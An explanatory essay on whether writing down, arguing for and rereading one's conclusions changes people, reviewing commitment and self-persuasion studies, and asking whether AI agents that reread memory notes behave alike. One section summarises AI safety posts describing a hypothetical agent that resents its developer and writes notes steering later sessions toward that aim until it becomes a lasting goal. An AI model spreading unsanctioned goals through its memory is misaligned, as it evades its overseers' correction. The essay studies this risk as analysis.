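# How writing down, keeping and rereading one's own conclusions changes people, and whether AI agents that reread their notes are alike

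## What can change when someone returns to their own written conclusion?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether writing a judgment down makes it harder to give up, whether arguing for a position persuades the arguer, and whether going over a wrong done to them makes people angrier. The same questions now arise about AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Many agents save notes for themselves and read them back days later, which looks much like keeping a diary.

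Suppose a woman writes in her diary on a Monday, "my colleague is undermining me", and reads the entry a week later. By then she is surer of it, and angrier. The diary may not be the reason, because she may have done as many as five different things that could explain the change. She drew the conclusion from an incident or two, then wrote it down. She may also have argued for it in the entry, giving reasons why a missing meeting invitation could not have been an oversight, and dwelt on it during the week without opening the diary. Finally, she reread what she had written.

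Any one of these could have changed her without the others. If the brooding alone changed her, she would have changed just as much had she burned the diary on Tuesday. To show that rereading had an effect, we would need to compare her with a second woman who wrote the same sentence but never opened the diary again, and to show that writing did, we would need a third who reached the same conclusion but wrote nothing.

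Researchers have tested three mechanisms in experiments. Commitment is an act, such as writing down or announcing a judgment, that binds a person to that judgment and makes it harder to change. Self-persuasion is a change of attitude caused by arguments that the person produced. Rumination is repeated, hard-to-stop thinking about a distressing event, here mostly a wrong done by someone else. None of these is an effect of rereading itself, but rereading may trigger any of them again. A diarist may be reminded of the position she took, come across her old arguments, or start dwelling on the event again.

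In this research, an attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something. Researchers usually measure it on a rating scale, such as how much the diarist likes her colleague from 1 to 9. To compare results across scales, they use the effect size d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If people who reread a complaint rated their anger at 6 on average, those who didn't reread it rated theirs at 5, and the standard deviation was 2, d would be 0.5. If the ratings also followed a bell curve, about 69% of the rereaders would be angrier than the average person in the other group.

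Cognitive dissonance and self-perception are two common explanations of why people's own acts change their attitudes. Suppose the diarist wrote her entry in a temper and half believes that the colleague is a decent person. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which is said to push people to change one of them. She cannot undo having written the accusation, so she comes to think less of the colleague. Self-perception requires no discomfort, because she simply infers her attitude from her behaviour, as an observer would. She wrote the accusation, so she concludes that she believes it. A week-old entry seems well suited to this kind of inference, because she still has the behaviour on paper and may have forgotten the mood she was in.

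### How a saved note reaches a language model

A language model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it continues a text. Its context is the text it uses to produce its next words. During a session, the context accumulates instructions, the agent's own output and the results of its tool use. When the session ends, the context is gone, and the weights are normally the same as before. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula in which the model's output depends on fixed weights, current observations and whatever text the system retrieves from a memory store. A new note can change the retrieved text, but it doesn't change the weights.

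Anthropic's Claude models can keep notes between sessions with a feature called the *Memory tool*, according to its documentation. While working, the model uses the tool to create a text file in a memory directory, which the customer's software stores. In a later session, it uses the tool to view the directory and open a file, and the file's text is added to its context. It can also edit, rename or delete files. Little of this depends on the model's initiative, because Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to look at the memory directory "before doing anything else", advice to record "status / progress / thoughts", and a warning that the context may vanish at any moment.

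Other designs differ in what gets reread. *Memorix* (2026) describes agents whose rule files enter the context in full before work begins in every session, relevant or not. An ordinary file enters only if the agent opens it, so a sentence written there may never be read. Designs also differ in what an agent may revise. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent keeps a log of events and is told to add entries at the end and never rewrite or delete old ones. In a second file, for general knowledge, it merges new material into existing sections. Each new session starts with whatever the agent last wrote.

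The diarist is differently placed. If she loses the diary, Monday's decision is still somewhere in her head, along with a week of brooding. An agent that reaches a decision and saves nothing starts its next session with no trace of it. Deciding, arguing and dwelling can all take place inside a session, at least in the sense that the agent produces text of that kind, but they reach a later session only as saved text. (A developer could train the model further on its old sessions, which would change the weights. That is a different process from reading a note.)

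### Why the question matters for agents

Part of the interest comes from people who worry that AI systems could acquire goals nobody gave them. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how long-term memory could make an initially rare disposition common or stronger. In its example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note that inclines later sessions the same way, and over many sessions the concern grows into a lasting aim. The post calls the risk speculative and reports no clear examples.

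A later post, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, argues that although a model sees only its current input, changing that input may be enough for a goal to persist. The post calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because an agent that has such a goal also has a reason to recruit other sessions to it. It still rated consistent, deliberate misbehaviour by this route as quite unlikely in the models of the time. A goal could spread through notes without any counterpart to human commitment or rumination, because an agent writes instructions and later sessions follow them.

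*Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists several recent studies in which agents were misled by their own notes. Some agents wrote repetitive reflections that reinforced false beliefs, some recorded mistaken evaluations that became false memories, and some followed retrieved experiences so closely that they repeated old errors in new work. A narrower question is whether an agent also becomes surer of a conclusion just by rereading it. Answering that requires a standard for how sure the agent should be.

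### When a change is an error

Probability theory has a rule for how much new evidence should change confidence in a claim. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022) explain in *Bayesian Updating* that new evidence multiplies these odds by its Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the updated probability.

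Suppose the diarist starts with no view on whether her colleague is undermining her, so her odds are 1:1. She then finds that the colleague left her off a meeting invitation, which she judges three times as likely if the colleague is undermining her as if not. Her odds become 3:1, which is a probability of 3/(1+3), or 75%. She writes her entry that evening.

Suppose that a week later she has completely forgotten the invitation. Without the diary she would be back at 50%, but after reading the entry she may reasonably return to 75%. A reader can therefore change her mind a good deal on rereading without making a mistake. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, discusses a detective who has forgotten both his clues and his conclusion, and finds in an old diary that Professor Plum was the murderer. Barnett argues that the detective should treat the diary as he would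 treat another person's word, so what he may believe depends on his reasons for thinking his former self reliable, not on how good the forgotten clues were. The diarist's entry should multiply her odds by 3 only if she is three times as likely to write such an entry when its conclusion is true as when it is false. If she knows that she would write it in 90% of the true cases and, because she is often tired and cross, in 60% of the false ones, the factor is 1.5 and her confidence should rise only to 60%.

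Suppose instead that she remembers the invitation and is still at 75%. She reads the entry, takes it as a further reason, and multiplies her odds by 3 again, which puts her at 9:1, or 90%. If she does the same the week after, she reaches 27:1, or 96%, even though the colleague has done nothing in the meantime.

The arithmetic goes wrong because it treats the diary entry as evidence independent of the missing invitation. Orloff and Bloom allow Bayes factors to be multiplied one after another only when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that, once we know whether the claim is true, one piece makes the other no more or less likely. The diarist had only the missing invitation to go on, so given that, she would have written the same sentence whether the colleague was guilty or innocent. Once she has counted the invitation, the entry has a Bayes factor of 1 and the odds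 stay at 3:1.

Philosophers have debated the same point. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, sets out three options for what a rational person should count: both the evidence and her judgment, the evidence alone, or the judgment alone. Counting both seems to count the evidence twice, since her judgment rests only on that evidence. Weatherson argues against letting the judgment replace the evidence. That issue matters when two people disagree, but the diarist stays at 75% whether she counts only the evidence or only her judgment.

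People do sometimes count the same evidence more than once. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown quantity from four computer signals. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Another group received the 12 directly, then three messages that each averaged the 12 with one of the other signals. They could still work back to 7.75, but anyone who simply averaged the four messages would get 9.88, because the 12 counted several times. Most people either corrected almost fully for the repetition or hardly corrected at all. The error almost disappeared when there were only two messages. This suggests that a diarist with one entry about one incident would mostly get it right, while one with twenty entries that all go back to the same invitation is at more risk.

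Many notes are neither pure copies nor entirely fresh evidence, and the rule "count everything once" is too strict for them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much agreeing reports should count when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and as one if the reports are copies. The researchers then told four language models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost perfectly and ended up further from the right answer than without it. The reports came from outside sources, not the models' own notes, but the result is a reason not to tell an agent to disregard whatever it has written before.

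An entry can also mislead the first time it is read, as when the diarist was 75% sure but wrote a flat statement. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found the same loss of doubt in agents. As they condensed their memories, tentative remarks turned into settled facts, and the agents then acted on how confident the wording was, whatever its source. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model people who interpret each ambiguous sign to fit what they already believe and store only the interpretation. In their worked example, two people see an identical series of signs, one starting 75% sure of a claim and the other 25%. After eight steps they are at 99% and 14%. They moved apart because they kept no record of which signs were ambiguous, even though each counted every sign only once.

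An agent starting a new session usually has its note but not the evidence behind it, like Barnett's detective, so it is right to return to 75% confidence if its notes are reliable. Rereading alone doesn't raise that confidence. An agent that opens the same unaltered note in ten separate sessions starts each time with the same weights and the same text, and no record of the earlier readings. For its confidence to rise across sessions, it has to write something back. It might read its note, reread the emails the note was based on, count both as evidence, and save "very likely" in place of "probably". The next session would then start from "very likely".

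A note can also affect what an agent learns later. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that has stored the note "API X failed" (an API is a connection to another piece of software). The agent becomes less likely to try the connection again, so it misses the observations that could have corrected the note. Similarly, the diarist who stops having lunch with her colleague misses observations that could have corrected what she wrote.

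All of this applies to claims that are true or false. Anger and goals are neither, so they have no correct odds. The only way to tell whether rereading affected them is to compare a person or an agent who reread the text with one who was otherwise the same but did not.

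## Does writing a judgment down make people stick to it?

The best-known experiment on this question built on earlier work by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the early 1950s, Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after a group of actors posing as fellow participants had all picked the same wrong line. The right answer was easy to see, but many people still went along with the group some of the time. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), repeated the task with 101 students at New York University and had some of them write down their own judgment before learning anyone else's.

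Each student made two series of 18 comparisons. In one series the lines stayed in view, and in the other the experimenter removed them about three seconds before the first person answered. Everyone else gave the same wrong answer on 12 comparisons in each series, so each student had 24 chances to copy an error.

In the face-to-face setting, the student sat with three actors who spoke their answers aloud. In the anonymous setting, partitions separated four real students, who answered by pressing buttons. Each had a panel of lights that supposedly showed the others' choices, but the experimenter's accomplice controlled them.

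The students who wrote did so in one of three ways. Some used a Magic Writing Pad, which has a plastic cover that wipes the page when lifted, and erased each judgment after giving their answer. Others wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper. The experimenter told them nobody would collect it, and they threw it away after the series. The rest signed their sheets and knew they would have to hand them in. The table shows the average number of copied errors, out of 24, in groups of 11 to 13 students.

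| What the student did before learning the others' answers | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad, erased after each answer | 3.90 | – |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, thrown away after the series | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

In the anonymous setting, students who wrote nothing copied about a quarter of the errors. Those with the pad copied 16%, and those with either kind of sheet copied about 6%.

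In the anonymous setting, students who threw away an unsigned sheet resisted the group just as well as students who signed. Some retellings leave out the unsigned sheet. Menting (2022), in *Princip závazku a konzistence chování*, describes only the groups that wrote nothing, wrote and erased, or signed and handed in their answers, which makes the experiment seem to show that private commitment is good and public commitment is better.

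### Permanence or an audience?

Deutsch and Gerard had what they called a hunch that the unsigned sheet felt public, because students who write something indelibly tend to believe that others can see it. The pad felt private because the experimenter had convinced the students that nobody else would ever know what they wrote on it. If the hunch is right, an imagined audience accounts for most of the drop from 3.90 errors to 1.37.

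Permanence could also explain the drop. Students wiped the pad only after answering, so whether they used the pad or the sheet, they could see their own judgment when they pressed the button. But a student who wrote B on the sheet and then pressed A left a record of having given in, which stayed beside her for the rest of the series. She might have disliked that even if she was certain that no one else would look. According to Isenberg and Brauer (2022), people behave consistently both to maintain their view of themselves and to present an acceptable image to others.

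The sheet was both more lasting and more exposed than the pad, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of permanence from the effect of an audience. To do that, we would need a group with a lasting record that they were sure was private. Permanence would be enough to explain the result if those students copied about 1.4 errors, but the audience would be the better explanation if they copied about 3.9.

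The face-to-face results count slightly against the hunch. A real reader should deter people at least as well as an imagined one, yet students who signed copied more errors there than those who did not. The groups are too small for this to be strong evidence. The anonymous setting was also less anonymous than intended, since many students did not realise that the others couldn't tell whose answer was whose.

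It is less clear whether the pad did anything. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that it kept students from misremembering their first judgment after they had seen everyone else's, which would make it more a memory aid than a commitment. But it cut errors by about 1.1 when the lines stayed in view and by about 0.9 when they were gone, and a memory aid should have helped more when students could not look again. They also suggested that acting on a judgment, even by writing it on a pad, makes it less tentative. The evidence for either explanation is weak. The total difference between using the pad and writing nothing reached the 5% significance level on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and neither series reached it alone.

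### The judgments were mostly right

The students in this experiment stayed accurate by sticking to what they had written down, nearly all of which must have been correct. The comparisons were easy, and people in Asch's control group, who judged the lines without any pressure, made fewer than one error each on average. Deutsch and Gerard drew the hopeful conclusion that groups can use the same social pressure to get their members to trust their own experience.

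The diarist who wrote "my colleague is undermining me" is in a worse position than the people who judged the lines, because she based her entry on one missing invitation. If the lines had been so similar that half of the written answers were wrong, the same attachment to those answers would have preserved errors as well as truths. We would learn more about diaries from a test like that, with a majority that was sometimes right, so that people who stuck to their answers would not always be accurate.

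Deutsch and Gerard counted the students' answers, which may not always have matched what the students believed. In another version of the anonymous setting, nobody wrote anything, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors. Copied errors rose to 12.47 out of 24, although copying could only hurt the group's chances. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and they probably didn't all come to see the lines differently. Some of the students who wrote nothing in the main experiment may also have known the right answer and pressed the wrong button. Writing their answers down would have made it harder for them to give a wrong answer, but it wouldn't have made them more certain of their own judgment.

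Direct replications of the pad-and-sheet comparison are hard to find. Menting ran a loose replication in Prague with 30 students. Each took a knowledge test alongside three actors who chatted and copied from one another. Half the students had first signed a consent form that included a promise not to cheat. Seven of these 15 cheated, compared with 13 of the 15 who had signed nothing (p = 0.02).

This agrees with the idea that signing binds people, but only the students who signed had read a rule against cheating, and reading it could have been enough. The promise was also the last item on a long form, and Menting had to exclude one student who had not read it properly. The actors themselves recorded who cheated. Both cheaters and non-cheaters denied that the signature had been decisive. Menting takes this as a sign that commitment works without people noticing, but the students could equally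 have been right.

### Harder to change, or more extreme?

If writing down a view does bind people to it, it could do so by making the view stronger or just by making it harder to change. The psychologist Charles Kiesler argued, most fully in his 1971 book *The Psychology of Commitment*, that committing oneself to an attitude makes it more resistant to attack but not more extreme.

Writing down an attitude can make it harder to change without changing the attitude itself. To detect this, a researcher has to challenge the attitude and measure it again. Suppose the diarist rates her colleague 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, both before and after writing her entry, and then a friend speaks up for the colleague. The diarist's rating might have risen to 5 without the entry, but with it the rating rises only to 3.5.

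Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, tested a less obvious prediction of the theory. They paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their existing beliefs, then gave everyone a strong argument for the other side. Those who were paid more resisted the argument less. A well-paid person can attribute the act to the money, so the act commits her less to the belief. On this account, a diary entry that nobody asked for should commit its writer more than a statement her employer paid her to make.

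*Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (1964), a report from the Educational Testing Service, found a different pattern in people who committed themselves to a position before hearing a persuasive message against it. The message changed their beliefs but not their behaviour. Among people who had made no commitment, it changed both. This fits the suspicion that Deutsch and Gerard's students were controlling their answers more than their opinions. It is also a reason not to infer that someone still believes an old note because she keeps acting on it.

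Other results suggest that commitment can make a view more extreme after all. Cioffi and Garner (1996), in *On Doing the Decision*, asked undergraduates to volunteer for a university committee. Some students indicated their choice by marking two items on a form that affirmed it, while others did so by leaving blank two items that affirmed the opposite. Those who had marked their choice were more extreme in their decision, and the difference remained six weeks later.

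This need not refute Kiesler. The students who actively agreed also gave more types of reasons for their decision, and giving those reasons may have committed them in a way that marking the form alone could not. If so, they partly persuaded themselves. Students who actively refused saw themselves as more resistant to social influence, which sounds like self-perception, as if they had inferred from saying no that they were able to resist.

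Self-perception may occur even when people only believe they performed an act. *The cognitive impact of past behavior* reports that giving participants feedback about their supposed past behaviour shifted both their attitudes and their later decisions. Part of the effect came from thinking about what the behaviour would lead to, and another part did not depend on those thoughts.

A person may also have no existing attitude for a commitment to protect. In a large field experiment described in *Active Decisions and Pro-Social Behavior*, Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder asked people individually to say yes or no to giving blood. Being asked substantially increased donations among people who had not fully formed a preference beforehand. The researchers propose that the question both helped people form a preference and committed them to it. The diarist might be in this position if she felt only a vague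 unease about her colleague until she put it into words.

People can also become surer of something just because they have acted on it. Menting recounts two older studies, one in which people grew more confident in a horse after betting on it, and another in which voters expected their candidate to do better after they had cast their ballots. This is close to choice-supportive bias, in which people become more confident in an option because they chose it, without new evidence.

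In the usual experiment on choice-supportive bias, people rate several options, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen option's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. But Chen and Risen argued that this can happen even if choosing changes nothing, because ratings are noisy (described in Sharot, 2010). Suppose someone would give Greece a 6 and Portugal a 4 on an average day, but today gives both a 5. Asked to choose, she picks Greece, which she has preferred all along. Next time she rates them 6 and 4. Her ratings have moved apart only because the first ones were off.

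What someone chooses to write in a diary already reflects which way she leans, and her later ratings may show that leaning more clearly even if writing did nothing to strengthen it. Comparing people who chose to write with people who didn't therefore can't show whether writing had an effect, so the experimenter has to decide at random who writes.

### Do people keep promises they have written down?

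Many researchers have measured commitment by what people go on to do, because it is easier to count who turns up than to measure an attitude. Cialdini (2004), in *Harnessing the Science of Influence*, advises charities that people are more likely to fulfil pledges that are uncoerced, public and "put in ink". But in one of his own examples, nothing was written down. The psychologist Steven Sherman telephoned residents of Bloomington, Indiana, and asked them to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if asked. Many said they would. When the charity called a few days later, the number of volunteers was up by 700%. So people can commit themselves by speaking, and this result gives no reason to think that writing has a special effect.

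Cialdini supports his case for active commitment with Cioffi and Garner's second study, in which students volunteered for an AIDS education project. Of those who turned up to do the work, 74% had agreed actively. Wylie Communications' *Promises, promises*, drawing on a popular book that Cialdini co-wrote, reports that nearly half of the active volunteers turned up, compared with 17% of the passive ones. These figures are consistent if the two groups were the same size, since turnouts of 49% and 17% would then make active volunteers 74% of those who came. According to Blissbook's *To Commit is Legit*, students in the active group had to fill in a "yes" box and then copy out a statement of their decision, so active agreement involved some writing.

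Some students in the passive group may have skipped the two items on the form without reading them, and they then counted as volunteers who failed to show up. The active form filtered such students out, so active volunteers would probably have turned up more often even if copying the statement had no effect on anyone.

*The Buy-In Effect* (Dykstra, O'Flaherty and Whillans, 2025) deals with this better. It reports an experiment, run with the Oregon Department of Transportation, in which 27,227 employees who were inactive users of an old carpooling platform were invited to join a new one. A randomly chosen group could join with a single click, while the rest had to re-enter their home address, work address and employer. The extra typing cut sign-ups by 25%, but the typing group took 1.6 times as many carpool trips per week over four months, counting everyone assigned to each group, including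 those who never joined. Because the comparison includes everyone, the result cannot be explained by the typing filtering out less committed people.

The difference in the raw totals is smaller. Of 9,417 trips, the typing group took almost 800 more than the one-click group, a ratio of about 1.2 if the groups were the same size. The 1.6 must therefore come partly from the group sizes or the statistical model. In a second experiment, run online with its analysis registered in advance, people who answered 15 questions to sign up for another session were 37% more likely to return the next day than people who signed up with one click.

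Dykstra and colleagues suggest that the effort may make the activity seem more valuable, or may simply make people pay attention and remember that they signed up. Typing in an address is also very different from writing down a judgment. Still, the result is the strongest recent evidence that even a dull task done at the moment of deciding affects what people do weeks later.

In *Commitment and Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis of promises in general, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) pooled the results of environmental studies in which some people committed themselves to a behaviour. They describe the literature as mixed, but conclude that commitment changes behaviour in both the short and the long term. The effect was clearest when the comparison group had received no treatment. An effect is easiest to find in that comparison, because people who make a pledge also get attention and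 a reminder of what they are supposed to do. Lokhorst and colleagues say that how commitment works still needs explaining.

According to Dykstra and colleagues, a later meta-analysis of 83 randomised trials found that various interventions to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour had modest effects while they ran, but none that lasted after they ended. The trials tested other methods as well as commitments, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it makes it hard to assume that a pledge keeps working for months by itself.

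People can also keep a promise after their reasons for making it are gone. In a 1978 experiment that Menting describes, Cialdini and others asked psychology students to take part in a study held early in the morning. Students were more likely to agree if they were asked before being told the time, and they kept to their agreement when offered a chance to back out. The early start counted against taking part, but they acted as if it hardly mattered. A diarist who kept to her entry after learning that an automatic system sent the meeting invitations would be making the same mistake, although she, unlike the students, has promised nobody anything.

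### A first answer changes the next one

Most of the judgments discussed so far were ones that people announced or might have imagined someone reading. Experiments on perception remove most of this social pressure. The experimenter also knows the true answer, and so can measure exactly how far a first judgment shifts a second one.

In 2018 Talluri and colleagues showed people evidence in two batches. In the numerical version, each batch was a run of eight numbers. After the first batch, people said whether the average was above or below 50, and after the second they estimated the overall average. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* describes the analysis, which treats the estimate as a weighted sum of the two batches, with separate weights for trials where the second batch agreed with the person's first answer and trials where it did not. The second batch got more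 weight when it agreed with the first answer, both in this version and in one where people judged the direction of moving dots. For example, someone who has said "below 50" is pulled further down by a second batch that averages 45 than she is pulled up by one that averages 55.

People in this experiment gave new evidence the wrong weight, depending on what they had already said. This error differs from the double counting that might raise the diarist's confidence when she rereads her entry. A diarist could make both errors, and she could misweigh new evidence without rereading anything.

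Confirmation bias doesn't seem to stop people from taking in unwelcome evidence. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports brain recordings made while people weighed evidence after a choice. The recordings showed no sign that the brain registered contrary evidence less precisely, but people used that evidence less in their next decision. People also look for evidence that supports what they already believe (*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*).

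First impressions do not dominate in every task, however. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, note that in seemingly equivalent perceptual tasks, some researchers have found that people give too much weight to early evidence, and others that they give too much to late evidence. They offer a model to explain the difference.

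Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, studied what happens without new evidence. People saw an array of tilted lines, said whether its overall tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference mark, and then used a joystick to show the exact angle. When the true angle was close to the mark, their estimates were too far from the mark, on the side they had just named.

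Luu and Stocker explain this with a model in which people treat their own first answer as a fact. Suppose someone's best guess is that the tilt is 2 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. There is then about a 34% chance that the tilt is anticlockwise. She answers "clockwise". If she now rules out every anticlockwise angle and averages the rest, her estimate rises from 2 degrees to about 4.8. The estimate changes only because she treats a 66% judgment as certain. This is like the diarist being 66% sure, writing "my colleague is undermining me", and then working out how badly on the assumption that the sentence is true.

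Their third experiment matters most for the question of commitment. Instead of asking for a first answer, Luu and Stocker told people at the start of each trial which side the tilt would be on, and the information was always correct. The bias was almost the same. It was slightly smaller near the reference mark, as the model predicts when the category is given and never mistaken. So people did not need to have made the judgment themselves for it to pull their estimates. (Tests that show a language model an earlier answer, or hide it, run into the same question of whether ownership matters.)

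They may not need to state a judgment either. Luu and Stocker reanalysed an experiment by other researchers in which people gave the estimate without ever naming a side. The estimates still split into two clusters, one on each side of the mark. When the experimenters secretly moved the mark by six degrees, the clusters moved with it. Apparently people judged which side they had seen without anyone asking them to.

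The three experiments that Luu and Stocker ran themselves were small, with five people in each, though each person completed many trials. *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* lists other studies that found similar biases in judgments of motion, tilt and number. Luu and Stocker concede that a rival explanation could account for their own results. On that view, the brain relies most on the nerve cells best at telling the two sides apart, and must then use the same skewed signal to estimate the angle.

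If their account is right, the bias may still be worth having. Two or three seconds passed between seeing the lines and estimating the angle, and by then people's memory of the lines had faded. If they had relied on that memory alone, they would often have contradicted their first answer. Because they trusted the answer, they contradicted it in only about 4% of trials, mostly through slips such as pressing the wrong button. Barnett's detective has much the same reason to trust his old diary, because he has forgotten his clues.

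## Do people persuade themselves by arguing a case?

The diarist also argued for her conclusion in the entry, and doing so may have made her more convinced of it. The earliest experiments on this effect involved talking, not writing. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King published a study in which students met in groups of three. Each gave an informal talk on one topic from a prepared outline and listened to the other two speak on theirs. Every outline argued for a prediction far from what the students had said on an earlier questionnaire. One, for example, predicted that television would put many cinemas out of business.

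On two of the three topics, the speakers changed their predictions more than the listeners did. On the third, a coming cure for the common cold, speaking made no clear difference. Janis and King noticed that speakers on this topic had mostly kept to the outline, while speakers on the other two had added their own arguments and examples. In a follow-up two years later, students who read a script and then improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read the script aloud, even though the improvisers were less pleased with their performance. People seem to persuade themselves more by making up their own case than by repeating someone else's.

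The 1954 speakers had also spent time with the outline before they spoke, and the quality of the talk the listeners heard depended on the speaker. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, describes an experiment he ran with Rosita Albert that removed both differences. About 180 students were randomly assigned to write five arguments that undergraduate education should provide either career training or a general education. Each student then studied five arguments for the opposite side, written by another student, for about as long as the writing had taken. Because every set of arguments was used once as its writer's own and once as another student's reading, the arguments people wrote were on average no better than the ones they read.

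After a 20-minute unrelated task, the students leaned towards the side they had argued for. Greenwald's test statistics imply a difference of about d = 0.4 between the two groups' opinions. The difference in memory was much larger, about d = 1.9. Students recalled many more of their own arguments than of the other student's, and they also rated their own as more original.

This experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so the 0.4 is the difference between two groups that were pushed in opposite directions. If both moved equally far, each moved by only about 0.2.

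Tate, in *A Comparison of the Relative Immunizing Effect of Counterattitudinal Advocacy*, says early research generally showed that people change their views more when they argue for a position they disagree with than when they hear a message in its favour. Greenwald agrees that most studies found this, but notes that some reviewers considered the evidence equivocal. In *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, Miller, Wozniak and colleagues had psychology students who held a mistaken belief either write or read an essay supporting the scientific view. Writing corrected the belief more often than reading or ordinary teaching did.

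### Does the change last?

The usual evidence on whether the persuasion lasts is a 1967 experiment by W. A. Watts, in which some students wrote an essay arguing for a position and others read a persuasive message for it. Both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount at first. Six weeks later, the readers' opinions had moved back toward where they started, but the writers' had not.

Because the two groups started level, a bigger initial change cannot explain the later difference. But the writers reported talking and reading more about the topic during the six weeks. Writing may have made them more interested in it, and the conversations and reading that followed may have maintained their opinion. The same could happen to the diarist if she writes her entry on Monday and complains to a friend on Tuesday. To find out whether writing has a lasting effect by itself, we would have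 to stop people from returning to the topic, which is hard to do for six weeks.

Janis and Leon Mann found an effect that lasted even longer. They had young women who smoked act the part of a patient learning that she had lung cancer, while others listened to a recording of such a session. Eighteen months later the women who had acted the part were still smoking less. But acting the part was frightening in a way that arguing about undergraduate education is not, so this result is weak evidence of how long an opinion lasts after someone argues for it.

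### Debaters who did not choose their side

People usually argue for what they already believe, but in competitive debating the organisers assign sides at random. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, which used 19 motions in total. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and then debated for about an hour. They answered questions at the start of the tournament and just before and just after each debate.

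The questions measured debaters' belief in facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. To measure confidence in their side's case, debaters also estimated the probability that teams arguing the same side would win most of the debates in other rooms. Their faith in their own skill should not affect that answer. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

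The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions. The table shows how far their beliefs differed once they had a side to argue.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on the nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

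The first two gaps before the debate correspond to d = 0.26 and d = 0.23. The gap in donations was not statistically significant before the debate, but it was afterwards. An earlier paper from the same project, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered only the first two tournaments and reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes on their side. At the two later tournaments, held online, this effect was absent before the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters hurried through the donation question because it was the last and most complicated one. Another possible explanation is that people change their minds more easily about a statistic than about what deserves their support.

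Debaters had moved toward the side they were told to defend after 15 minutes of preparation, before the debate began. An hour of hearing the other side did not clearly bring them back. (The data on confidence after the debate come only from the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 beforehand, so it hardly grew.) They had been listening, since the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The debates did, however, bring left-leaning and right-leaning debaters closer together. Their factual beliefs differed by 4.6 points before the debates and by only 1.4 afterwards.

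At the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates, although everyone had since argued about at least one other subject. Debaters had answered the same questions at the start, so a wish to be consistent should have made them repeat their old answers.

### Did higher stakes make debaters more accurate?

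Debaters could win money for accurate answers. At the online tournaments, the prize for a given question was randomly set at 5 or 50 euros. In the version published in 2022, Schwardmann and colleagues describe the effects as robust to this tenfold increase. For factual beliefs, the gap was about the same, at 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. For confidence, it fell from 9.0 to 5.0. This drop was not statistically significant, but it is far too large, and too imprecisely estimated, to be evidence that stakes make no difference.

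The larger prize was also a weaker incentive than it sounds. If a debater said a statement was 70% likely to be true, she won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − 0.7)², or 91%, if it was true, and 1 − 0.7², or 51%, if it was false. If she privately thought the chance was 60%, reporting 60% gave her a 76% chance of the prize, and reporting 70% gave her a 75% chance. Overstating her confidence by ten points would therefore cost her 50 cents on average if the prize was 50 euros. The actual cost was even lower, because the researchers paid out on only a couple of randomly chosen answers. A lawyer deciding whether to settle has much more to lose by overestimating her case.

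Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as overconfident in their side's case. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it either. The tournament's adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters, predicted its average size quite well.

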